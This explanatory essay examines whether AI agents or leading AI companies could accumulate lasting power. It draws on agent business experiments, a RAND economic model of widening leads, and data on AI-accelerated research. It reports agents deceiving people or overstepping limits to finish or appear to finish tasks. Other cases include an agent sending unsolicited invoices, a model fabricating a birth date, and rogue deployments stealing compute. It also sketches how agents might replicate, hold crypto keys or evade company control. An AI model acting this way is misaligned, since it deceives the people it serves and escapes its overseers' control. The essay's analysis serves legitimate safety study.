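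METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, sometimes egregiously, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This is the best available evidence on whether current agents seek lasting power, because METR drew on incidents that companies had reported to it privately as well as on public ones. Some cases may have gone undetected because the companies' monitoring varied in quality, but the agents' weakness at stealth makes it less likely that they were hiding anything large.

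A short-term motive could also become a long-term one if the task were longer. An agent that will cheat to pass a test this afternoon has no use for money next year. But if its owner tells it to maximise profits over a decade, the same motive to do well at the task gives it a reason to hold on to money for that long.

METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their cybersecurity test was scored.

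### Earning money

An agent that earned money could buy compute instead of stealing it, and the seller would have no reason to shut the agent down. Several experiments have tested whether agents can earn money.

AI systems do well in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and pays a fee of $2 a day. Some suppliers go out of business or try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the rankings with an average final balance of about $15,500 over five runs. The best scores have been rising by roughly $820 a month.

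Astra ended the year with 31 times the money it started with, but it couldn't expect to do that again the next year, because one vending machine has a limited number of customers. Thirty-one machines would need 31 good locations and people to repair them. The argument from steady accumulation requires returns to stay high as wealth grows, and success with one small business doesn't show that they would.

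Real customers have been harder to handle. Anthropic, working with Andon Labs, put a version of its model Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first, partly because staff talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which newer models ran the shop with better tools and an AI chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

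One of the most useful changes was making the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The AI chief executive, meant to stop the shopkeeper from being too generous, helped less. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused.

The shop was also bad at protecting what it had. During a vote on a name for the AI chief executive, one employee convinced the agent, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed a colleague's suggestion. The agent then mistook the vote for an election and announced that the colleague had been elected chief executive. The experimenters had to overrule it and give the job to Cash. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked the agent into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training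 the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the weakness may be temporary, since a company could train a tougher negotiator.

Andon Labs has since tried a full-sized shop. Its founders signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave a company credit card and $100,000 to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. About five months later, according to Slashdot, $60,000 was left, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model. At that rate, the remaining money would last another seven or eight months.

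In the newest experiment, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents chose their own businesses. Three leading models each started five, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business ran for 77 hours with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a website and a way to take payments. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within a day.

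| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing little business, as it rarely advertised and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Claude came closest to running real businesses, mostly by selling funeral programmes and energy reports for building permits, but it spent about $1,710 to earn $698.

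Part of that loss arose because only 1.7% of the people who clicked on Claude's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. At the human rate, the same clicks would have brought in around $1,640, nearly enough to cover the costs if the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil. So Claude may not be far from breaking even. But these figures leave out the cost of running the model, and 77 hours just before Christmas is a short and unusual test.

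That missing cost can be large. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports on an experiment in which seven agents, each with a computer and $300, were told to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. Together they used about $2,800 of computing, or $400 each, more than any of Claude's five businesses took in. They also spent about $360 of their starting money and earned nothing except $5 that one agent paid itself. Most chose to sleep for more than half of the experiment, one for over 40 hours straight.

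Bottleneck Labs had fewer rules than Andon Labs, and some of its agents behaved badly. One, running on xAI's Grok 4.5, sent job seekers so many messages that one of them complained publicly. Another, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, sent strangers 50 invoices worth $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that it was a legitimate way to sell. Nobody paid, and the experimenters cancelled the invoices. The Qwen agent tried to get money it had no right to, but it was acting on its owner's instructions, so its conduct is little evidence of whether it wanted money for itself.

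### Who owns the money

All the money in these experiments belonged to people or companies. In law, an AI is property and can't own anything. Every agent that ran a business depended on accounts that a person supplied and could close.

The same is true of other legal acts. Luna couldn't sign the lease on its shop. When an employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna issued warnings and recommended dismissal, but humans reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). In the Andon Labs experiment, Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses and asked for human help 21 times. Gemini twice made up a date of birth for a sign-up form, which Claude refused to do, calling it "a false statement about identity".

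A company could give an AI something close to ownership. The simplest way is for a human director to follow all of the AI's recommendations, though the director could stop at any time. The law professor Shawn Bayern has proposed a more radical arrangement under American law. Someone sets up a limited liability company, writes an agreement that commits it to do whatever a given program decides, and then withdraws as its only member. The company can still own property and make contracts, but no person owns it. It is doubtful whether this would last, because many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for a certain period. Legislators could also close this loophole if anyone started using it on a large scale.

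Cryptocurrency makes it easier for an AI to hold money without legally owning it. Banks check who their customers are, but a cryptocurrency network transfers coins for anyone who has the right secret key. An AI agent with the only copy of a key could therefore keep and spend coins without anyone opening an account for it.

Control of this kind is less secure than ownership. If a thief copied the key and emptied the wallet, the agent couldn't go to court. It would also have to store the key on a computer whose owner might find the key or switch the machine off. An agent with plenty of coins could rent computing time from a company that accepted them, but anyone selling it a building or a power connection would usually want a legal person to sign the contract.

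### Whether agents could multiply

In 2024, METR estimated that rogue agents could multiply to a large scale if they earned money, bought compute and used it to run more copies of themselves. There is now later evidence on each of these steps.

Suppose each copy earns e dollars a month after business expenses and needs c dollars of compute a month, and that the copies spend all their earnings on running copies the following month. Suppose also that people find and shut down a fraction s of them each month and seize their earnings. The number of copies then changes each month by a factor of

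(1 − s) × e / c

If AI copies spend everything they earn on running more copies, their number grows only when each copy's monthly earnings divided by its monthly cost, multiplied by the share of copies that survive the month, is above 1. If nobody interferes and each copy earns 10% more than it costs, the number of copies doubles in a little over seven months and grows a thousandfold in about six years. If each copy earns twice what it costs but people shut down half of them every month, the number stays the same.

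For lawful business, the problem is e. All 15 of Andon Labs' businesses lost money even before compute costs. The shop in Anthropic's office did better, but people stacked its shelves and rescued it from its mistakes, and a rogue agent would not have that help. Fraud might pay more. The Qwen agent's invoices earned nothing, but human criminals make a great deal of money from fraud, so the agent failed more from lack of skill than from lack of opportunity.

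Agents that steal compute don't have to earn money to pay for it, so their growth depends mainly on how quickly people find them. ROME's owner noticed the misuse through a standard firewall, and METR judged that a company determined to shut down a rogue deployment would succeed. METR also lists finding security flaws among the tasks that agents do well. This skill could help them break into other people's computers, but they currently lack the stealth to stay there.

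AI agents in 2026 therefore seem unable to replicate at large scale by either route. However, they are limited by a lack of skill, and Vending-Bench scores show that at least one relevant skill is improving quickly.

### The distance to a dominant position

In Davidson's calculation, a company trying to outgrow the world starts with $1 trillion of physical capital. An agent with $1,000 would have to double its money 30 times to reach that amount. Each of Andon Labs' 15 businesses ended with less than its original $1,000.

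The gap is as wide for influence and infrastructure. The Qwen agent persuaded one programmer to recommend its service publicly in exchange for a free audit. Luna manages a shop, but Felix, the shop's clerk, said the job was almost like running the store himself while an AI kept a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended.

An AI might not have to build up a fortune from $1,000, though. Agents inside the leading AI companies already do a significant amount of engineering, using far more compute than any of these small businesses could afford. The companies provide that compute because they find the agents useful, and they can take it back. A rogue deployment that began there would start with expensive chips and a reliable power supply, and would need only to stop the company from noticing or regaining control. That would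 depend much more on stealth and strategic judgement, the abilities METR found weakest in early 2026, than on the ability to run a shop at a profit.

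## A formal model of when a lead grows or shrinks

Unlike an agent with $1,000, a country or company with trillions of dollars might be close to dominating others. It could reinvest its AI earnings while its rivals copied what they could, and its lead would grow or shrink depending on which happened faster. In February 2026, Sytsma, an economist at RAND, published a model of this contest. The model includes copying, which the growth equation in Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world leaves out.

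The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, each made up of one or more countries. The leader begins with a head start of between three months and two years. It has a decisive economic advantage if economic feedback keeps widening the gap after the head start ends. This definition depends on whether the lead keeps growing rather than on its size, so even a leader that is far ahead lacks the advantage if the follower is catching up.

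### Three gaps

Sytsma tracks three gaps between the blocs. The technology gap, Δx, is the difference in how much each unit of labour produces. The deployment gap, Δz, is the difference in how much AI labour each economy uses. The hardware gap, Δh, is the difference in the chips, data centres and energy available to run AI. He assumes AI can do any job a person can. If every person had two AI workers as productive as themselves, the economy would have three times as much labour.

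All the gaps are differences in natural logarithms, so doubling a gap squares the ratio between the two blocs. A technology gap of 0.25 means the leader's technology is about 28% better, and a gap of 0.5 means it is about 65% better.

Once the head start is over and while hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year by

Change in Δx = λx Δx + β Δz

Change in Δz = ρ Δx + λz Δz

Change in Δh = μ Δy + λh Δh

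where Δy is the gap in income per person. The three λs show what each gap does if left alone. A negative λ means that it closes as the follower copies, buys or builds what it lacks, and at −0.14 it halves in about five years. A positive λx means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster still, as in an intelligence explosion.

The other symbols represent the ways the gaps affect one another. Using AI widely produces data and experience that improve it (β), better AI is worth using more widely (ρ), and a richer bloc can build more hardware (μ). *Economic Feedback Loops*, a section of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), describes a similar loop from output to computing power to better AI, and notes that "output" can mean one company's revenue as well as a country's GDP. The same reasoning could apply to a company that reinvests its earnings.

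### When hardware is plentiful

Sytsma invented four cases to show how the equations behave. In the "scaling wall", followers catch up quickly and using AI does little to improve it. In the "flywheel", followers also catch up fairly quickly, but use and improvement strongly reinforce each other. The last two rows give the results of his tests for each case.

| | Scaling wall | Stable gap | Flywheel | Intelligence explosion |
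|---|---|---|---|---|
| λx | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| λz and λh | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| β | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| ρ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| μ | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Lead with plentiful hardware | Fades | Grows | Grows | Grows |
| Lead with scarce hardware | Fades | Fades | Grows | Grows |

Suppose the technology gap is 1. In the scaling-wall case, this adds 0.1 a year to the deployment gap. The deployment gap also shrinks by a quarter of its size each year, so it settles at 0.4. Learning from the extra use adds 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.02 a year, to the technology gap, while copying removes 0.25 a year, so the lead shrinks. In the flywheel case, the deployment gap would settle at 4.5. Learning would add about 4 a year to the technology gap and copying would remove only 0.2, so the lead would grow.

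The same reasoning gives a general test. When λx and λz are both negative, the lead grows if

βρ > λx λz

For the scaling wall, the left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625. For the flywheel, the left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04. If λx is positive, the right side is negative, so the lead grows no matter how little the leader learns from using its AI.

### When hardware is scarce

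A leader that wants to use AI much more widely than its rival may run out of chips or electricity. In the model, this happens when the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap. Extra AI then does nothing until there is hardware to run it, so Δh replaces Δz in the first equation, and a further term, −τ(Δz − Δh), holds back deployment in the second. If investors also respond quickly to higher productivity, the income gap is Δx + Δh. For the three cases without self-improving AI, the lead now grows if

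βμ > λx (λh + μ)

In the stable-gap case, the two sides are 0.01 and 0.015, so the lead fades, but it would take about 32 years to halve. With plentiful hardware, the same lead would have grown, because βρ is 0.08 and λxλz is only 0.0225, so a chip shortage can protect the follower.

It doesn't protect the follower in the flywheel case, where the two sides are 0.09 and 0.02. The leader's income buys hardware, which lets it use more AI, learn more and earn more. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat. The technology gap grows more slowly than in the original flywheel, doubling about every four and a half years instead of every year. The yearly doubling requires plentiful hardware and can't last, because deployment soon outgrows the supply.

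The flywheel numbers also suggest that the bloc with the best AI may not be the one most likely to lead in the long run. When hardware is scarce, a hardware lead improves a bloc's long-run position about three and a half times as much as an equally large technology lead. In an article about the model, Sytsma discusses DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese AI system that appeared to match leading American ones in January 2025, and argues that catching up in capability doesn't close a gap in deployment or infrastructure.

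Slow investment delays the income gap that the leader's technology creates, but it changes neither inequality, so an unstable loop between technology and deployment remains unstable.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the real values of these symbols, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He used the spread of smartphones as a guide to how fast deployment gaps close, and construction times for chip factories and data centres as a guide for hardware. The range for μ runs from a few tenths of a percent of world output, roughly today's spending on cloud infrastructure, to 10%, the level of a wartime effort. He had no precedent for β and ρ, so he let both vary from 0 to 1.

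The lead faded in 21% of the runs. In 28% it grew, but the gap in income was still less than a hundredfold after 20 years, and in 51% the gap was larger than that. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common. The share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap was 39% with slow investment and a three-month head start, and 62% with fast investment and a two-year head start. But the share in which the lead faded stayed between 20% and 24% throughout, because in this model the size of a lead affects how soon it becomes extreme, but not whether it grows.

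To go from equality to a hundredfold gap in 20 years, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) found advantages of 25 points or more by 2045 for economies where AI agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, compared with economies that use AI only as a tool. But a rival bloc would have little reason to limit itself to using AI as a tool.

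Many of the leads that grew were much smaller. In runs where the gap was widening but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years. These leads still count as decisive economic advantages under the model's definition, though a gap of that size would hardly be a defeat for the follower.

In Sytsma's article, self-improving AI was present in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 82 runs, 80 reached it through the hardware moat and two through the pure flywheel. The gap typically took about 14 and a half years to appear without self-improving AI and about ten years with it, although some runs with it took three.

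These shares depend heavily on which values he allowed, so they are not probabilities. He drew λx evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which means about 62% of the runs assumed self-reinforcing technology. Given his other ranges, the lead had to grow in all of those runs, and it reached a hundredfold gap in about 78% of them. In the roughly 1,500 runs without self-reinforcing technology, the lead reached that gap in only about 5% and faded in more than half. Someone who accepted all the other ranges but gave self-reinforcing technology a 20% chance would expect a hundredfold gap about 20% of the time, not 51%.

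The upper limit of 0.5 is partly a guess. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's estimates of faster software progress, then assumed that half of that progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after copying. If only a tenth remained, the limit would be about 0.2, and about 41% of the draws would have a positive λx.

His use of the estimate has another problem. The estimate describes how much faster the leader's technology would improve each year, which is a fixed amount, but λx multiplies the existing gap. If the leader begins 28% ahead and gains a fixed 0.5 a year, its technology is about 190 times better after ten years. With λx at 0.5 and no other feedback, it is about ten thousand trillion times better, an absurd figure that comes from equations with no ceiling. The model is more useful for studying whether a lead grows or shrinks than for predicting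 its size.

### Stepping in at a fivefold gap

Sytsma then went back to the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap and let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. He tried two policies, each at three strengths, and kept each in place for the remaining years.

"Full-stack denial" combines tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains and building of new infrastructure. At medium strength, it cuts β and μ by 20%, tightens the hardware bottleneck, and slightly lowers λx and λh. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, purchasing rules and platform restrictions to stop the leader's AI from spreading through other countries. This policy mainly weakens the link from better technology to wider use. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20.

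| Policy | With self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works so well without self-improving AI because it weakens several links in the loop at once, as the flywheel case illustrates. With scarce hardware, the two sides of the test start at 0.09 and 0.02. Strong denial changes them to about 0.044 and 0.042. The lead still grows, but so slowly that the gap would take more than a century to double.

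When the AI improves itself, most of those links hardly matter. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so a value of 0.3 would become 0.24 and the technology gap would still reinforce itself. In the runs where the policy failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed that gap by an average of 1.3 years, compared with 6.9 years without self-improving AI. A policy that cut λx more would do better, so the low success rate partly reflects Sytsma's assumption that controls could slow research only slightly. The high success rate without self-improving AI is uncertain because it comes from only about 80 runs.

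He concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-improving AI, where strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if it began early enough. The other runs fit less well, because strong denial worked about equally well across the early starting points he tried, and tripling the strength of denial at the fivefold gap raised its success rate from 30% to 93%.

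In these runs, the follower can also restrict the leader's chips and construction without losing anything itself, even though it has only a fifth of the leader's income, and the leader never retaliates. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) lets each side sabotage the other. In the simplest version of its game, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. If that is right, the leader might face interference long before its income is five times the follower's, and it might be interfering with the follower too.

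### Copying, power and permanence

The results also depend on how fast copying works, and it works much faster in the model in Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*. In that model, a follower starts six months behind and at first gets about 81% of its progress from what the leader has already discovered. Copying closes about 10.6% of the gap in AI capability each month, and would by itself halve the gap in six and a half months. At the fastest rate that Sytsma allowed, a technology gap takes more than two years to halve.

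Using Gan's rate in the flywheel case reverses the result when hardware is scarce. The right side of the test rises from 0.02 to about 0.13, above the 0.09 on the left, so the lead fades. Gan chose the rate to fit a scenario rather than measuring it, and an AI method may be easier to copy than everything else that makes an economy productive. Still, both models depend on how quickly followers catch up, and neither includes a measurement of it.

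Sytsma assumes the copying rate stays the same however large the gap becomes. He accepts that a follower far behind might catch up faster, since it would have more to copy. If so, fewer leads would grow, and some of those that did would level off at a very large gap instead of growing without limit. He also assumes that AI replaces human labour perfectly. In a version without that assumption, a decisive economic advantage can still arise, but the loops through deployment are weaker while people do most of the work.

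Even a hundredfold gap would not automatically mean dominance. The model measures income per person, which is already hundreds of times higher in Luxembourg than in Burundi, yet Luxembourg does not rule other countries. A similar gap between two blocs with hundreds of millions of people each would matter far more, but the leader would still have to turn its wealth into power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a country with AGI would need to find tasks that AGI could do cost-effectively, and that converting AGI's abilities into power might sometimes be unworkable. Sytsma's model contains no wars or alliances, and he leaves open whether economic dominance would become military or political dominance.

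He also assumes that each bloc's AI reliably does what its operators want, so the model describes people using AI to outgrow other people and has no bearing on whether an AI would take over for itself. A leader that lost control of its own systems halfway through would still be the winner in the equations.

Sytsma is inconsistent about whether the advantage would last. He calls falling behind "essentially permanent" in the preface, but writes in the conclusion that the outcome is not permanent and that rivals could still contest the lead. The later view fits the model better, because the simulations stop after 20 years and hold the rates of copying, learning and reinvestment constant unless a follower intervenes. A new way to make chips, a leaked model or a change of government could alter any of these rates, and a growing lead could then start to shrink.

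## Whether leads in the AI industry are widening

Sytsma had to guess how quickly followers copy a leader and how much a leader's AI speeds up its own research. The AI industry now provides rough measurements of both. The leading companies' models are still only months ahead, but these companies are earning far more money and doing research faster than a year ago.

### How far behind the followers are

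Researchers usually measure the lag by comparing closed models, which a company keeps on its own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison also shows roughly how far China is behind the United States.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to estimate how many months open models trail closed ones. In October 2025, it put the average lag at three months. Its next estimate, covering the first months of 2026, was four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later estimates of the lag, which are longer but come from narrower tests.

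| Published | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Broad index | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | Broad index | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly, judged from photos | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

These figures don't show that the lag doubled during 2026. Open models may have been that far behind in cybersecurity all along, and the extra month on the broad index could be noise. For example, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 came out three days apart in April 2026. They scored 151.6 and 158.2, but their uncertainty ranges overlap.

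An average can also hide much longer lags. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open reasoning model. But R1 did not match o1 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, several other Chinese models had roughly caught up with DeepSeek 11 months after o1-preview's release, but none had caught up with OpenAI.

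A steady lag in months can still mean a growing gap in ability. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, so a model three months behind in 2025 was missing about as much progress as one nearly six months behind in 2023. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that the open model GLM-5.2 reached the level of GPT-5.4 in June 2026, only 3.4 months behind it. Both scored about 51 on another broad index, but by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

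### How followers catch up

One way to catch up is distillation, in which a follower sends the leading model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The follower gets much of the benefit of the leader's training without having to discover how the leader did it. But it can't start until the leader lets outsiders use the model, and it still has to do its own training afterwards.

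Published methods also help followers catch up. DeepSeek described how it trained R1, and the other Chinese developers reached R1's level on WeirdML within months. It is hard to say how much either kind of copying shortens the lag, because followers also hire experienced staff and make their own discoveries.

Followers can also come close to a leader's performance with far less training compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the index less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about an eleventh of the 6.6 × 10²⁵ it estimates for GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, but even if it is several times too high, Moonshot used much less compute.

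### Why better algorithms could help either side

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes the kind of data on Anthropic's models that AI companies rarely share. His colleague Sam McCandlish said the same day that many recent gains in capabilities had come from better algorithms and not only from more compute. He added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

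Epoch AI's data fit this claim. It estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored slightly higher. Both compute figures are speculative, and the ranges for the scores overlap.

The more algorithms matter, the easier it should be for followers to keep up, because researchers who change jobs can take ideas with them but not data centres. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that the importance of algorithms undermines plans to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough. A reply points out that McCandlish was talking about most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more computing power.

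But a company can also keep an algorithm secret, which it can't do with a large data centre. When METR investigated Anthropic's research in 2026, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic also believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their figures.

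So far, such secrets seem to give leaders an advantage of months rather than years. If leaders had been accumulating many methods that nobody else could find, open models should have fallen steadily further behind on the broad index, but as of May 2026 their lag had grown by a month at most.

Even a leaked algorithm may help a follower less than the leader. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence that many of the most important improvements help mainly in large training runs. Suppose a new method makes a small run twice as efficient and a large run ten times as efficient. A follower that steals it but has only enough compute for small runs gets the twofold gain while the leader gets the tenfold gain, so the follower ends up further behind than before either company had the method. Compute also limits how many ideas a company can test, and IT之家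 reports that McCandlish still regards compute as an important foundation for AI research.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Secrets would be worth much more if a company's own AI kept producing new ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some of the best data on how close this is. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents finished without human intervention an estimated 23% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October, they finished 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. However, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

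The agents' success also varied widely with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI criticised the agents' judgement. Of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the researchers credited people with the ones they discussed, but they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped with key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

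To measure the effect on progress itself, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The figure may be lower because Anthropic had partly been catching up with its rivals.

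Doubling the speed of progress would require a much larger increase in the researchers' own speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, and experimental compute hasn't sped up either, then

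speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in labour)

The labour speed-up therefore has to be between 2² and 3², or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to Cotra's estimate, though people are often poor judges of how much a tool helps them.

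This is strong evidence that AI now speeds up research, but it doesn't settle whether the process can sustain itself. In Eth and Davidson's terms, r could still be below 1, in which case progress would accelerate while AI took over more of the work, then slow down once little was left to take over. Cotra extrapolates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but its analysis of bottlenecks is among the material Anthropic removed.

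Faster research widens a lead only if the leader speeds up more than its followers. Suppose a follower is four months behind and both companies are progressing at the same rate. If the leader then doubles its speed and the follower doesn't, the follower will be eight months behind a year later. If both double their speed, the lag shrinks to two months, as Kokotajlo came to recognise.

OpenAI and Anthropic both report rapidly growing use of agents, so neither has an obvious advantage. Followers can rent many of the same models, but heavy use is expensive. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, agents for 500 researchers would cost $300 million a year. A large technology company could afford this, but few universities or start-ups could. Leaders also pay less than list price for their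 own models and can use them before anyone else.

### Revenue, compute and deployment

The leading companies' revenue is growing much faster than their lead in model quality. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate early in 2026. A developer that gives its model away can match some of the leaders' abilities but gets none of this revenue, which the leaders can spend on compute.

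OpenAI's lead in revenue didn't stop Anthropic from catching up, though. By Todd's figures, OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At those rates, the faster-growing company would draw level in about a year if it started with a third of its rival's revenue. So the leading companies are pulling away from everyone else financially, but they still overtake one another.

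Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. A developer that signs long contracts for computing is betting that its sales will keep growing. If they do, the contracts will secure chips that competitors then can't buy, but if sales stall, the developer will owe money that a smaller competitor doesn't owe.

Compute is also growing quickly, but that doesn't mean one company's share of it is growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, an AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. It also thinks most of the world's AI compute is probably not used for frontier AI. Other owners therefore have enough chips to compete, but a rich leading company also has plenty of capacity to buy or rent.

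According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. If an owner with a million chips and another with 100,000 both expanded at that rate for a year, the gap between them would grow from 900,000 chips to 2.34 million, but the first would still have ten times as many. The absolute gap in compute is therefore almost certainly widening. There is less evidence that the ratio is rising, and in Sytsma's model the ratio determines whether a lead grows.

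All the leading developers also depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on these chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all the fast memory the chips need. An AI company can't expand faster than these suppliers allow, however good its algorithms are. But a company that books their output years ahead can leave less for everyone else, and a lagging competitor with a stolen model would still have to wait for chips.

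The shortage matters most for deployment, since a model that is free to download still needs chips to run on. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, faster than the number of chips, because each chip could do more. Yet Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply. Two companies with equally good models could therefore deploy them on very different scales. Revenue suggests that this gap in deployment is widening, but exaggerates it because people can run open models without paying their developers.

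### Models that outsiders can't use

Epoch AI measures the lags between released models, but the leading companies have better models that they haven't released. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, as 机器之心 described in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI has also published data on its own unreleased model from November.

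Leaving out these hidden models can considerably distort estimates of progress and of leads. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included. A follower four months behind the best released model would be seven months behind a leader whose internal model was another three months ahead. Followers have unreleased models too, so the real lag could instead be shorter than the public one.

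More disclosure would make it easier to tell whether one company's lead is growing. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that companies report how much of their research is done by AI and how they divide their compute, and it plans to give outside evaluators access to check its own figures. But outsiders would also need comparable data from Anthropic's competitors.

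A company that wanted to extend its lead could keep its best models to itself for longer. Nobody else could distil them, and only its own researchers could use them. But it would lose the sales that pay for its chips, which it could hardly afford for long unless investors or a government made up the difference.

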